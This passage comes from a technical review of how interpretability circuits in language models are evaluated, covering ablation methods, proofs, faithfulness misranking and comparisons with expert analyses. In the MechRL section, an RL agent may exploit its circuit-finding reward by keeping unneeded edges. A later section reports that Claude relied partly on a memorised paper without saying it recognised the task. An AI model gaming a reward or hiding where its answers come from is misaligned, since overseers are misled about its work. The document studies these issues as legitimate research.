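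Here $a_k$ is the activation and $g_k$ the gradient at step $k$ of $K$. Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 0.9 in the first step and to 1 in the second, but the output stops responding once the activation reaches 0.9. The gradients are then 1 and 0. EAP-IG estimates an effect of 0.5, while CEAP gives the correct value, 0.9. Wu and colleagues proved that when several branches add up, CEAP always ranks them by their true effects, while EAP-IG sometimes misranks them. In their experiments, resampling changed CEAP's circuits about as much as EAP-IG's, or less.

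Even with better estimates, circuits depended on wording. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each sentence in a test of subject-verb agreement, and these circuits formed two groups according to the sentence template. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups. The researchers conclude that finding one circuit for an entire task may be impossible, since a task can be expressed in countless ways.

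This seems to conflict with Méloux and colleagues, who found an average Jaccard index of 0.80 after paraphrasing prompts, but they compared circuits averaged over whole datasets and didn't paraphrase the agreement task. An average can be stable even if it combines several mechanisms. Low overlap alone doesn't prove that the mechanisms differ, but Wu and colleagues also report an intervention that failed to transfer. To make the model favour plural verbs, they patched one sentence using a circuit found on another, and the model favoured singular verbs instead. Running each template's circuit on all the other templates would show how common this is.

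### Circuits with a proof

All these scores come from a finite number of inputs and ablations. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), replaces sampling with proof. A circuit $C$ is patching-robust on an input $x$ if

$$\left\|f_C(x \mid \text{rest} = \alpha) - f_N(x)\right\| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } \alpha \text{ reachable from inputs in } Z$$

Here $f_N$ and $f_C$ are the outputs of the network and the circuit, and $\alpha$ is a set of activations for everything outside the circuit. $Z$ is a continuous region of inputs, and $\delta$ is the largest permitted error. The condition amounts to resampling ablation with every source in $Z$, including the one that produces the largest error.

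To prove the property, Hadad and colleagues join two copies of the network. The first runs the circuit on $x$, while the second runs the full network on any input in $Z$ and supplies the activations for everything outside the circuit. A program for verifying neural networks then checks whether the error can exceed $\delta$. The search starts with the whole network and removes a component only if the proof still succeeds without it.

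The table gives the share of circuits that passed this check on four sets of images, depending on how the search chose them.

| Images | Zero ablation | Mean ablation | Proof | Average time with proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 46% | 33% | 100% | 90 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 58% | 56% | 100% | 12 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 38% | 41% | 100% | 48 minutes |
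| Aircraft runways (TaxiNet) | 57% | 63% | 100% | 3 minutes |

The proved circuits pass by design, so their size is more informative. They were about as large as the others, which means the guarantee took extra time but added hardly any components. The ordinary searches took less than a second, though. All the networks were small image classifiers, and verification programs can't yet handle large language models. The guarantee also covers only the chosen region and error, and it doesn't establish what any component does.

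Hadad and colleagues also distinguish four meanings of "minimal". Their example is a network whose six components compute $x_2$, $x_1$, $x_1$, $x_1 \oplus x_2$, $x_1 \oplus x_2$ and 0, where $\oplus$ means exclusive-or. The network combines their outputs with exclusive-or, so everything cancels except $x_2$.

| Kind of minimality | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one component breaks it | All six components |
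| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | Components 1, 2 and 3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any combination of components breaks it | Components 2 and 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | Component 1 |

A circuit made of components 1, 2 and 3 would pass a minimality test that removes one component at a time, even though 2 and 3 cancel and could both be removed. A search that works this way can get stuck at such a circuit. Hadad and colleagues prove that the search reaches a subset-minimal circuit if adding components never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful. Ordinary faithfulness scores don't satisfy this condition, because adding a suppressing head can move a circuit away from the model's result. Shi and colleagues saw faithfulness rise and fall as they removed edges from the IOI circuit. Requiring proof that a circuit is robust to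 changes in both the input and the patch can restore the condition, provided that the patches cover at least the same region as the inputs and activations from different inputs can be freely combined.

### Disagreement about what faithfulness means

A proof still requires someone to choose what the circuit should match. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, November 2026) argues that the word "faithfulness" leaves three choices open: what the explanation claims about the model, which comparisons bear on that claim, and how to combine the results. They studied explanations that identify important parts of an input, rather than circuits, and showed that common criteria can rank two such explanations in opposite orders even when every measurement is exact.

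The same reversal is easy to construct for circuits. Suppose the earlier example also has a component D, whose signal heads A and B both need. Circuit {A, D} reproduces the model's answer when everything else is ablated, and ablating {A, D} removes the behaviour entirely, since B can't work without D. Circuit {D} can't produce the answer alone, but ablating it also removes the behaviour. A third circuit contains only A and the copy of D's signal that goes to A. It can produce the answer alone, but ablating it does no harm because B still receives a separate copy. This third circuit therefore ranks above {D} on sufficiency but below it on necessity.

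Shanklin and colleagues argue that an explanation's intended use should determine such choices. For IOI, Miller and colleagues similarly recommend zero ablation for someone who wants the circuit to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all, and mean ablation for someone who takes that behavior for granted and wants to know how the model selects between the names.

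## Circuits that score well for the wrong reasons

Researchers often use a faithfulness score to choose among several circuits for the same task. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of circuits of equal size and found that the higher-scoring one was sometimes worse at reproducing the model's answers on new inputs.

### Misranked pairs

Each circuit $C$ received two scores. Validation faithfulness measures how closely the circuit's output distribution matches the full model's on 100 prompts:

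$$F(C) = -\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{x\in V}\text{KL}\big(p_N(x)\,\|\,p_C(x)\big)$$

Here $V$ is the set of validation prompts, and $p_N$ and $p_C$ are the output distributions of the model and the circuit. A perfect match gives 0, and worse matches give negative numbers. The held-out score, $Q(C)$, is the share of answers on 100 other prompts for which the circuit's top choice is the same as the model's. (For the greater-than task, $Q$ is the share of completions with a later year.) A pair counts as misranked if

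$$Q(B) > Q(W) \quad\text{but}\quad F(W) > F(B)$$

so that the worse circuit, $W$, gets the higher faithfulness. $Q$ always uses resampling ablation, while $F$ can use resampling, mean or zero ablation.

In the first experiment, Geng and colleagues took published circuits and swapped some of their parts for parts outside the circuit. With resampling for both scores, $F$ misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs, depending on the task. They used no search method, so none could have caused these errors. On greater-than, changing only the ablation used for $F$ from resampling to zero raised the rate from 4.4% to 53.4%, which is worse than random guessing. The circuits that $F$ wrongly ranked higher were on average 25.5 points worse on $Q$.

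The second experiment used circuits from four automatic search methods: EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP. ACDC removes an edge whenever doing so barely changes the output, and Edge-SP learns by gradient descent which edges to keep. The table covers the IOI, greater-than, docstring and acronym tasks, and compares only circuits that the same method found for the same task.

| Search method | Misranked, resampling | Misranked, mean ablation | Misranked, zero ablation | Average loss in $Q$ when misranked, resampling |
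|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% | 1.8 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% | 1.1 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% | 0.9 points |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% | 2.0 points |

### Context distortion

The proposed cause is context distortion. Components inside a circuit receive signals from components outside it, and an ablation replaces those signals. Suppose a name mover works properly only if it receives a signal from some head outside the circuit. Resampling replaces that signal with one from a different sentence, so the name mover may attend to the wrong word. A worse circuit that doesn't depend on the signal would be unaffected and could score higher.

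To test this, Geng and colleagues selected 100 pairs of circuits that differed in $Q$ by at least half a point and that $F$ misranked on both sets of prompts. They left the circuits unchanged but restored some of the outside signals to their values in the intact model. For each pair, they tried up to 50 random selections of signals, covering between 5% and 80% of the components that receive them. In 96 of the 100 pairs, at least one selection gave the better circuit the higher score on both sets of prompts. In 60 pairs, it was enough to restore the signals to about 5% of those components, typically just one component.

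This is good evidence that the replaced signals affect the ranking, but it is weaker than the figure of 96 suggests, because one success in up to 50 attempts counts as a repair and restoring 80% of the context makes both circuits much more like the full model. The same search might also reverse many correct rankings. Running it on correctly ranked pairs would show whether restoring the context improves rankings or merely changes them. Geng and colleagues don't propose restoration as a new way to score circuits, because the restored signals may supply information the circuit couldn't compute itself.

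### Problems with the held-out score

The misranking rates also depend on how good a measure $Q$ is. $F$ and $Q$ can disagree even without context distortion, because $F$ compares whole distributions and $Q$ compares only top answers. Suppose the model gives "Mary" a probability of 55% and "John" 45%. A circuit that gives them 48% and 52% is very close to the model (a KL divergence of 0.01) but has a different top answer. One that gives them 90% and 10% is much further away (0.41) but has the same top answer as the model. On this prompt alone, the first circuit would score better on $F$ and the second on $Q$, and it isn't obvious that the second is the better explanation.

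Sampling error probably explains some of the rest. Each of the 100 held-out prompts is run with three sets of replacement activations, so for a task with one answer per prompt, a single changed answer moves $Q$ by a third of a point. The average losses under resampling are about three to six answers out of 300, and another 100 prompts might well reverse the order of many of these pairs. Geng and colleagues also scored the circuits by logit difference and by probability difference. All three scores favoured the worse circuit in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons across the three ablations, but the loss in $Q$ was 5 points or more in only 144.

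The greater-than result is far too large to be noise, and it shows that zero ablation and resampling rank the same circuits very differently. But calling the zero-ablation ranking wrong assumes that resampling is right. There is some evidence against that assumption. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), a study of language models whose weights are mostly zero, reports that activation patching made good scores easier to get than mean ablation did, but produced circuits that were less complete and "qualitatively unsatisfying".

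A high $Q$ doesn't identify the right mechanism either. The published docstring circuit matched only 34% of the model's answers, and the circuits found by three of the four search methods matched slightly more on average. Geng and colleagues accept this limitation and claim only that $F$ can favour circuits that reproduce the model's behaviour less well. A ranking of circuits is weak evidence if it holds under only one ablation.

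### Searching for the highest score

These problems become more serious when a search method tries to maximise faithfulness, because the search can exploit anything that raises the score, and it may have many circuits to choose from. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) uses the term "strong circuit non-uniqueness" for when a model has two faithful circuits that share few edges. A high score then isn't enough to decide which circuit to report.

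Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, applied this kind of pressure directly by training an agent to find circuits in GPT-2 small through reinforcement learning. The agent starts with the 3,000 edges that EAP-IG ranks highest, out of about 32,000, and removes them in batches until it decides to stop. After each cut, its reward is the change in

$$\Phi = w\left(1-\frac{k}{K}\right) - \lambda\max(0,\,\tau - f)$$

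where $k$ of the $K = 3{,}000$ edges remain, $f$ is the circuit's faithfulness (1 for a perfect match), $\tau$ is a target, and $w$ and $\lambda$ are weights. The agent therefore gains by removing edges until $f$ falls below the target, after which a large penalty applies. The reward doesn't depend on whether the remaining edges are the ones the model normally uses.

The agent trained on variants of three tasks (IOI, greater-than and docstrings), and Khadka then ran it without further training on seven new ones, where its circuits had a faithfulness of 0.83 or more. Khadka recognised that the agent might be exploiting the reward and made three checks on these circuits:

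- **Recovery.** For the six tasks with published analyses, the circuits contained 42 of the 44 components that those analyses name.
- **Necessity.** After the circuit was ablated, the rest of the model had a faithfulness between −0.05 and 0.04.
- **Specificity.** Random circuits of the same size had a faithfulness of 0.00.

All three checks are sensible, but a large circuit can pass them easily. The agent's circuits had between 480 and 1,175 edges, and the graph has only 158 nodes. Even the smallest circuit averages six edge ends per node, so it probably includes most of the published components. The recovery check also does not penalize extra components. Beating a random circuit is easy too, because a few hundred edges picked at random from the whole model are unlikely to form a working path from input to output.

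Khadka's comparison with ACDC suggests that the agent kept edges it didn't need. On multiple-choice questions, ACDC found a circuit with 217 edges and a faithfulness of 0.94. The agent's circuit passed all three checks but had 819 edges and a faithfulness of 0.87. Further training on the task reduced the circuit to 700 edges and raised its faithfulness to 0.93. ACDC found smaller circuits on nine of the ten tasks compared, but it usually used more computation than the agent, not counting the agent's training.

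A tougher baseline takes the same number of edges from the top of the EAP-IG ranking. The agent's circuits were at least as faithful as this baseline on nine of ten tasks, so the agent had learned something beyond the ranking it started with. But this comparison uses the measure that the agent was trained to maximise. A better test of the circuits would use new inputs and a measure that the search did not use.

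### The model's own mistakes

One such measure is whether a circuit makes the same mistakes as the model. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, ran GPT-2 small on 100,000 IOI prompts and found 884 on which it preferred the wrong name. They then measured how often several circuits agreed with the model, separately for prompts it got right and prompts it got wrong. These are the results with mean ablation:

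| IOI circuit | Faithfulness | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published circuit, 26 heads | 0.96 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 1.17 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 0.99 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 1.49 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

This gap barely affects an overall score because the model makes so few mistakes. The published circuit agrees with the model on about 98.8% of all prompts. A program that always named the right person would agree on 99.1% without explaining how GPT-2 works. The held-out score $Q$ has the same weakness, since 100 prompts would include only about one of the model's mistakes.

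The gap may simply arise because models tend to make mistakes when two answers are nearly tied, and any small change could then alter the result. To test this, Zhang and colleagues compared mistakes with correct answers that were equally close. The gap remained on IOI but shrank in several tests on science questions. It reversed for one circuit in Llama-3.1 8B, which agreed with 54.9% of the model's mistakes and only 46.7% of the equally close correct answers.

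For IOI, they also looked for what the published circuit had left out by searching for attention heads to restore at particular token positions. They made 63 additions and tested the expanded circuit on 26,000 new prompts, 225 of which the model got wrong. The share of these mistakes that the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while its agreement with the model on correct answers fell from 99.3% to 98.9%.

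Two controls make this convincing. Random additions of the same kind reproduced between 17% and 41% of the mistakes. Adding a constant preference for the wrong name, large enough to reduce the number of correct answers by the same amount, reproduced only 20%. The restored heads must therefore carry information about which prompts the model gets wrong.

Some of that information comes from the object in the sentence. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the restored signals about the object with signals from a copy of the sentence that had "snack" as the object, the circuit went back to the right name on 107 of the 137 newly reproduced mistakes. When they held the S-inhibition heads' outputs fixed, 68 of those 107 corrections disappeared. So the object being given can influence which name the model avoids, and the published explanation doesn't include this influence.

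As Zhang and colleagues say, an explanation of the model's behaviour must reproduce the model's mistakes, but this isn't sufficient, because a circuit can also reproduce more mistakes simply by being less accurate. Under resampling, the published circuit's agreement on mistakes rises to 40.6%, but its agreement on correct answers falls to 91.2%, so both figures are needed. The test can't be run on tasks where the model is always right.

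### Parts that matter to every task

Evidence for a circuit can also be real but too broad, most simply when the test runs more of the model than the circuit contains. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of any component the circuit uses as a source. If a circuit in GPT-2 small includes a single edge from head 5.5 to head 9.9, this method would keep more than 200 edges from head 5.5. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that scoring circuits this way in the Pythia models raised their accuracy by up to 85 percentage points over a test that kept only the circuit's edges.

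A circuit can also be necessary for a task because it is necessary for almost everything. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks in five language models, including addition, Boolean logic, IOI and science questions. They then ablated each circuit and tested the model on all six tasks. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the drop in accuracy on task $A$ after ablating task $B$'s circuit, the specificity gap for $A$ is

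$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B\neq A}\Delta_A^B$$

A gap near zero means other tasks' circuits matter as much to task $A$ as its own circuit does. The table gives results for two search methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching. Consistency is the share of parts in a typical single-example circuit that appear in at least half the examples.

| Parts in the circuit | Specificity gap, EAP-IG | Specificity gap, relevance patching | Consistency, EAP-IG | Consistency, relevance patching |
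|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLPs | 0.7 points | 5.4 points | 88.6% | 78.4% |
| Single MLP neurons | 29.4 points | 26.8 points | 3.9% | 4.5% |

For most tasks, ablating the circuits of heads and MLPs did more damage than ablating random sets with the same number of each. These circuits would therefore pass a standard necessity test with a matched control, and only the comparison with other tasks reveals the problem. The EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.56, while the circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, so the choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did.

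Li and Subramani point out that the search may be right to include a shared component in every circuit, since models may use the same general mechanisms for many tasks. But we then learn little from that component about how the model does any particular task. The neuron circuits have the opposite weakness, since few neurons recur from one example to the next.

### Matched controls for ablated heads

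Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, applied similar controls to single heads in GPT-2 small as it completed a repeated sequence of four words. Huang ablated each head on half the examples, picked the five heads with the largest effects, and tested them on the other half. Ablating one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.41 on average, compared with 0.03 for random heads and 0.05 for random heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 random sets of five heads matched the chosen five.

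Those results show that the heads matter, but not that they matter specifically for copying. When Huang subtracted the damage on arithmetic questions, the remaining advantage over random heads was uncertain ($p = 0.078$), and it weakened in a larger run ($p = 0.274$). Induction heads are also supposed to be the ones that copy repeated sequences, but none of the five is an induction head in the IOI circuit. Four are in the first two layers, where damage can spread to everything later.

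Huang also found that an easy programming mistake could change which heads look important. The code under review removed a slice of the attention layer's final output, after the layer had mixed the contributions of all its heads. The effects measured this way barely correlated with the effects of removing one head properly ($r = 0.06$), and the two top-five lists shared no heads.

Matched controls work less well when the chosen heads are concentrated in the first layer, where a few heads can matter to everything the model does. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) compared heads chosen for particular tasks with ten random sets from the same layers. For one task in Pythia, ablating the chosen heads lowered accuracy by 38 points. Ablating the random sets lowered it by 21 points on average, with results ranging from a gain of 1 point to a loss of 73. The average alone would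 have been misleading, because some random sets did far more damage than the chosen heads.

*When Circuits Are Too Broad* combines several such controls into "unit tests" for mechanistic claims. Applied to a proposed circuit for detecting the repeated name in IOI, they might look like this:

- **Irrelevant rewrites.** Ablating the circuit should have the same effect when the store becomes an office or the drink becomes a book.
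- **Matched negatives.** It should have little effect on a similar sentence with three different names, because there is no repetition to detect.
- **Off-target damage.** It should leave the model's predictions on unrelated text mostly intact.
- **Cheap baselines.** It should do better than an intervention of the same size chosen by a simple rule.

The proposal also includes plotting the effect on the task against the damage to other abilities at different intervention strengths. Suppose one intervention lowers task accuracy by 40 points and other abilities by 2, while another lowers them by 60 and 35. The first is better evidence of a specific mechanism, although its effect on the task is smaller. A small pilot on distilgpt2, a compressed version of GPT-2, found cases where looking only at the target effect hid failures involving particular words and negation. This shows that the controls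 can be useful, but not how often published circuits would fail them.

### Moving a head's activation to another prompt

Even a specific effect doesn't show what a component does. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, separates four kinds of evidence for a claim such as "this head selects addition":

1. **Necessity.** Ablating the head damages the behaviour.
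2. **Decodability.** A simple classifier can read the requested operation from the head's activation.
3. **Repair.** After ablation, restoring the head's original activation in the same prompt undoes the damage.
4. **Transfer.** Moving the activation into a prompt that asks for subtraction makes the model add.

Quirke tested attention heads in three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The clearest case was in Qwen2.5-7B, on questions about adding and subtracting clock times. Ablating five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, making that answer about 6.5 times less probable. The largest effect on any other kind of question was 0.486. A classifier could also read task information from the selected heads.

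Head 0.0 was the most important of the five. Restoring its original activation over the prompt repaired 0.82 of the damage, while restoring it over the answer repaired only 0.06. From this, a researcher might conclude that the head reads the requested operation from the prompt and passes it on.

For the transfer test, Quirke copied the head's activation from a time-addition prompt into a matched time-subtraction prompt. The log-probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.209, making that answer more than three times as probable. In the control, the activation came from another prompt with the same operation as the target, and the log-probability of that prompt's answer rose by 1.338. The addition prompt had no advantage, so the patch seems to carry over general information about the source prompt rather than an instruction to add. This makes sense for a head in the first layer,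 which reads the token embeddings directly.

The repair test couldn't have revealed this, because restoring an activation in its original prompt restores everything it contains. In Quirke's main comparison, eight heads or groups of heads passed the repair test over the prompt, and all eight failed the transfer test. In some cases, the patch had almost no effect.

The evidence for these failures is limited. Quirke ran the full transfer test on only about 8 of the 15 model-task combinations, with 25 prompts per task and no confidence intervals for the main comparison. The difference between 1.209 and 1.338 could therefore be noise, although transfer would have succeeded only if the addition prompt had done clearly better than the control.

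The larger uncertainty is whether the test would detect a transferable operation if a head carried one. Quirke tried two positive controls. Adding a known task direction to Qwen raised its success rate from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task unclear, but adding it had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for something else. One of three small transformers trained to add and subtract developed a compact signal for the operation, and changing that signal redirected 94% of its answers, compared with 33% for the best control. Neither case involves an attention head overriding an explicit request in a large model, so Quirke concludes only that the tested heads have not been shown to carry a transferable operation. Bayat Makou and colleagues had a closer positive control for their own transfer test. They trained six small transformers to use different components for two rules, and their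 method detected the difference.

Some components do meet the transfer standard, though. In the IOI experiments, the S-inhibition heads' position signal still worked when it came from a sentence with unrelated names. Activations with the original position signal had a much smaller effect.

Learned directions need to be compared with directions fitted to shuffled labels, not only with random ones. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) gave language models multiple-choice questions with a sentence saying that an expert favoured a particular wrong answer. This sentence strongly influenced the models' answers, and Eftekharizadeh tested whether they also used the expert's choice when explaining those answers afterwards. In one model, a direction that encoded the expert's choice affected the explanation more than random directions with similar geometry did. But a direction fitted by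 the same procedure to shuffled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. Most of the effect therefore did not depend on which answer the expert favoured, and a comparison with random directions alone would not have shown this.

### Which control exposes which error

The table includes the errors from earlier sections, with a case in which each control affected the conclusion.

| How a wrong explanation can pass | Control | Case |
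|---|---|---|
| The components barely matter, so swapping them is harmless | Ablate them as well | Deleting a layer of GPT-2 Medium did less damage than replacing it with its closest match |
| A flexible alignment map supplies the answer | Train the same map on an untrained network | Untrained Pythia models reached an IIA of 100% on IOI |
| A patch works through a dormant pathway | Patch the whole activation | In a GPT-2 MLP, patching one direction had a large effect, but patching the whole activation did not |
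| Errors cancel in the average | Compare results on individual inputs | A faulty adding program kept the same average error, but half its individual errors changed |
| The ablation happens to suit the worse circuit | Repeat the ranking with another ablation | Misranking on greater-than rose from 4.4% to 53.4% in the study by Geng and colleagues |
| A search keeps edges it doesn't need | Compare with the smallest circuit another method finds | ACDC needed 217 edges where Khadka's agent kept 700 |
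| The circuit does the task but doesn't behave like the model | Score the model's mistakes separately | The published IOI circuit reproduced 15.2% of them |
| The test runs more edges than the circuit contains | Ablate every edge outside the circuit | Accuracy fell by up to 85 points for Bayat Makou and colleagues |
| The parts matter to every task | Ablate other tasks' circuits | Li and Subramani found a gap of only 0.7 points |
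| Other heads in the same layers matter as much | Ablate many random sets from those layers | Some random sets in Pythia did more damage than the chosen heads |
| The code ablates the wrong thing | Check that only the intended head's output changes | Huang's two lists of top heads had none in common |
| A learned direction has a general effect | Fit another direction to shuffled labels | The shuffled version reproduced 61–76% of the effect for Eftekharizadeh |
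| A patch carries over the whole context | Patch from a prompt with the same computation | The control had an effect of 1.338, compared with 1.209, in Quirke's test |

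## Agreement with human experts and with known mechanisms

Controls can expose a bad explanation, but they don't show how often a high-scoring explanation is correct. To find that out, researchers have compared scores with published analyses by human experts, people's ratings of explanations, and known mechanisms built into models.

### Silhouette scores and expert groupings

Haklay and colleagues compared their weight-swap score with the experts on the five tasks for which they could compute it. For each grouping that their agent or the one-shot system produced, they paired its groups with the experts' groups, one to one, in whichever way put the most heads in corresponding groups:

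$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{n}\max_{\pi}\sum_j \left|K_j \cap G_{\pi(j)}\right|$$

Here $n$ is the number of heads, $K_j$ are the system's groups, $G$ are the experts' groups, and $\pi$ is the pairing. If the experts group five heads as {A,B,C} and {D,E} and the system groups them as {A,B} and {C,D,E}, they differ only on C, so the agreement is 80%.

They then calculated Kendall's τ between this agreement and the silhouette score. τ is the share of pairs of groupings that the two measures rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The last column shows τ converted back to the share ranked in the same order, ignoring ties.

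| Task | τ | p-value | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.739 | below 0.005 | 87% |
| Acronyms | 0.506 | 0.02 | 75% |
| Entity tracking | 0.378 | below 0.005 | 69% |
| Coloured objects | 0.318 | 0.02 | 66% |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | 0.034 | 0.81 | 52% |

On four of the five tasks, groupings with better swap scores tended to be closer to the experts'. This is encouraging, but the p-values overstate the evidence. Haklay and colleagues don't state how many groupings each correlation covers, but they probably pooled the two systems, because the entity-tracking result would have a p-value of about 0.05 with the 15 groupings from one system and about 0.003 with the 30 from both. Those 30 groupings are far from independent, since they come from only six analyses.

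Because the two systems are pooled, τ could also reach 0.52 if one system did better than the other on both measures, even if the measures were unrelated within each system. This matters most for entity tracking, where the two systems' average silhouettes differ by about twice the reported spread.

Researchers could run a stronger test without a language model. They would start with the expert grouping, move a few heads at random, and check whether the silhouette falls as more heads move. They could repeat this thousands of times, keeping the group sizes fixed.

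The near-zero result for Pythia-160M may be due more to the expert grouping than to the swap score. Four heads form single-head groups, and the silhouette of such heads is always 0, even when a system correctly keeps them separate from the others.

### Expert labels that don't fit

One of those four is head 2.6, which the published analysis calls a previous-token head. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show that pattern, so Haklay and colleagues ran the head on 150 examples from the Pile, a large collection of text. It attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. That is probably well above chance, so the label has some basis, and the head may behave more consistently on the IOI sentences that the label came from. But a different description of the head might also be right.

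The entity-tracking circuit in LLaMA-7B has a larger problem. Its experts assigned 40 heads to a group of "value fetchers", which find the object in the box that the question asks about and copy it to the output. Haklay and colleagues ran three checks on each head, using 500 examples. They measured how often the head attended most to the right object, how often its output most strongly favoured a wrong object from the prompt, and how often patching it from another prompt raised the right answer's probability by at least 1%. Here are five of the heads:

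| Head | Attends most to the right object | Favours a wrong object | Patching it helps the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15.5 | 90% | 0% | 15% |
| 18.3 | 89% | 2% | 4% |
| 21.3 | 72% | 26% | 3% |
| 24.5 | 17% | 66% | 18% |
| 14.13 | 2% | 0% | 11% |

Only 12 of the 40 heads attended most to the right object in more than half the examples, and five favoured a wrong object in more than half. Yet patching a head rarely helped the right answer; head 24.5 had the highest rate, at 18%. This may be because the heads fetch the object collectively. If their errors point to different objects, the errors partly cancel while support for the right object adds up. The label would then fit the group even though it is false of many of the heads.

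An agent that accurately described head 24.5 could therefore get a lower score for agreement with experts. Scores could also be too high, because Haklay and colleagues graded each description by having GPT-5 match it to the closest published one. The greater-than circuit has just one group of heads and one of MLPs, so a description could match by making clear which kind of component it was about.

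Under this grading, both systems did fairly well but didn't consistently match the experts. The agent made an average of 14.2 tool calls per component, but it did no better overall than the one-shot system, which ran no experiments. Haklay and colleagues argue that comparing final answers misses the value of the agent's research process, since the agent tested its hypotheses on new kinds of prompts. They may be right, but if the process doesn't lead to better answers, its value still needs to be shown.

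### Answers from memory

A system can also agree with the experts because their paper was in its training data. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 about the IOI circuit, without any experiments or web access, it listed every head in five of the six groups, and its only errors in those groups were two extra duplicate-token heads. GPT-5, the judge, reproduced less of the circuit. It listed two of the three name movers, but it mislabeled two duplicate-token heads as previous-token heads and attributed the analysis to Anthropic.

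The researchers could easily have missed that Claude knew the published analysis. Claude never mentioned while working that it recognised the task, and most of its descriptions avoided the paper's terms, though one from the one-shot system called head 9.9 a "name mover". Neither system reproduced the published analysis perfectly.

A judge could also rely on memory. The agent's summary for head 9.9 begins with the head's layer and number, so unless the researchers remove such details, a judge that knows the circuit could match the description without considering the rest of it.

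Claude can also do well by guessing. It wrote that it didn't know the entity-tracking circuit, but it described a plausible algorithm that broadly resembled the published one. Few circuits are well studied, and many of these use similar parts, so "a late head copies the answer" is often a safe guess.

To find out whether Claude used the experimental evidence at all, Haklay and colleagues gradually corrupted it. They replaced each tool's result with

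$$(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{original result} + \alpha\cdot\text{shuffled result}$$

so that $\alpha = 0$ leaves the evidence intact and $\alpha = 1$ scrambles it completely. Accuracy on IOI hardly changed at lower noise levels, but fell substantially once $\alpha$ exceeded 0.7. Claude therefore wasn't simply reciting the paper. The flat part of the curve is ambiguous, as the researchers acknowledge, because Claude may have been relying on memory or may have recognised the original pattern through the noise. The fall doesn't rule out a contribution from memory either, since strong contrary evidence could persuade Claude to abandon what it remembers.

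A cleaner test would be to shuffle the heads within each layer of GPT-2, which changes their numbers but not the model's behaviour, and run the agent again. If the agent still called head 9.9 a name mover after a different head had taken that number, it would be relying on memory. Claude could still remember which kinds of head to expect, and ruling that out would require testing it on a circuit that nobody has published.

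### Overlap with published circuits

Researchers also use expert circuits to grade methods that search for circuits automatically. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced the ACDC search method and treated grading as a classification problem, in which a search should find the edges in the published circuit and leave out the others. On the greater-than task, one ACDC run kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges, and human researchers had also found all 68.

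A single run depends on how strict the search is, so they varied the strictness and calculated the area under the resulting curve of true positives against false positives. The area is 1 if the search separates the two kinds of edge perfectly, and 0.5 if it does no better than chance. These are ACDC's results:

| Ablation and measure used in the search | Docstring | Greater-than | IOI |
|---|---|---|---|
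| Resampling, KL divergence | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Resampling, the task's own measure | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Zero ablation, KL divergence | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.54 |

Agreement on IOI ranges from good to barely above chance for the same model and published circuit. It is unclear from the table whether the low scores reflect a bad search or whether the search and the original researchers were measuring different things. For example, a search that maximises the logit difference discards the negative name movers, which lower it.

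Conmy and colleagues warn that human-found circuits probably include unnecessary edges and omit important ones. The published IOI circuit has 1,041 edges by their count, and nobody has confirmed each of them separately. They also used reference circuits from compiled programs, but Miller and colleagues later showed that one of these was correct only for zero ablation.

A circuit can also overlap heavily with a good one and still not work. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, found that EAP could miss an edge that the rest of the circuit depended on. On subject-verb agreement, its circuits in GPT-2 small were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. The more successful methods gave a high score to the edge from the input to the first MLP, which the circuit needs to work. An overlap score would give that edge the same weight as each of the hundreds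 of others.

They then compared circuits for nine tasks. For each task, they took the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85 and ran it on all the other tasks. If two tasks use the same mechanism, each circuit should work on the other task. Overlap did predict this on the whole, with a correlation of 0.86 for shared components and 0.83 for shared edges. But the extremes are easy to predict, since circuits with almost nothing in common rarely work on each other's tasks and nearly identical ones usually do. In between, overlap was a poor guide:

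| Pair of tasks | Component overlap | Faithfulness on each other's task |
|---|---|---|
| Naming a capital's country; naming a word's category | 0.58 | 0.61 one way, 0.20 the other |
| Greater-than with prices; greater-than with number sequences | 0.64 | High both ways |

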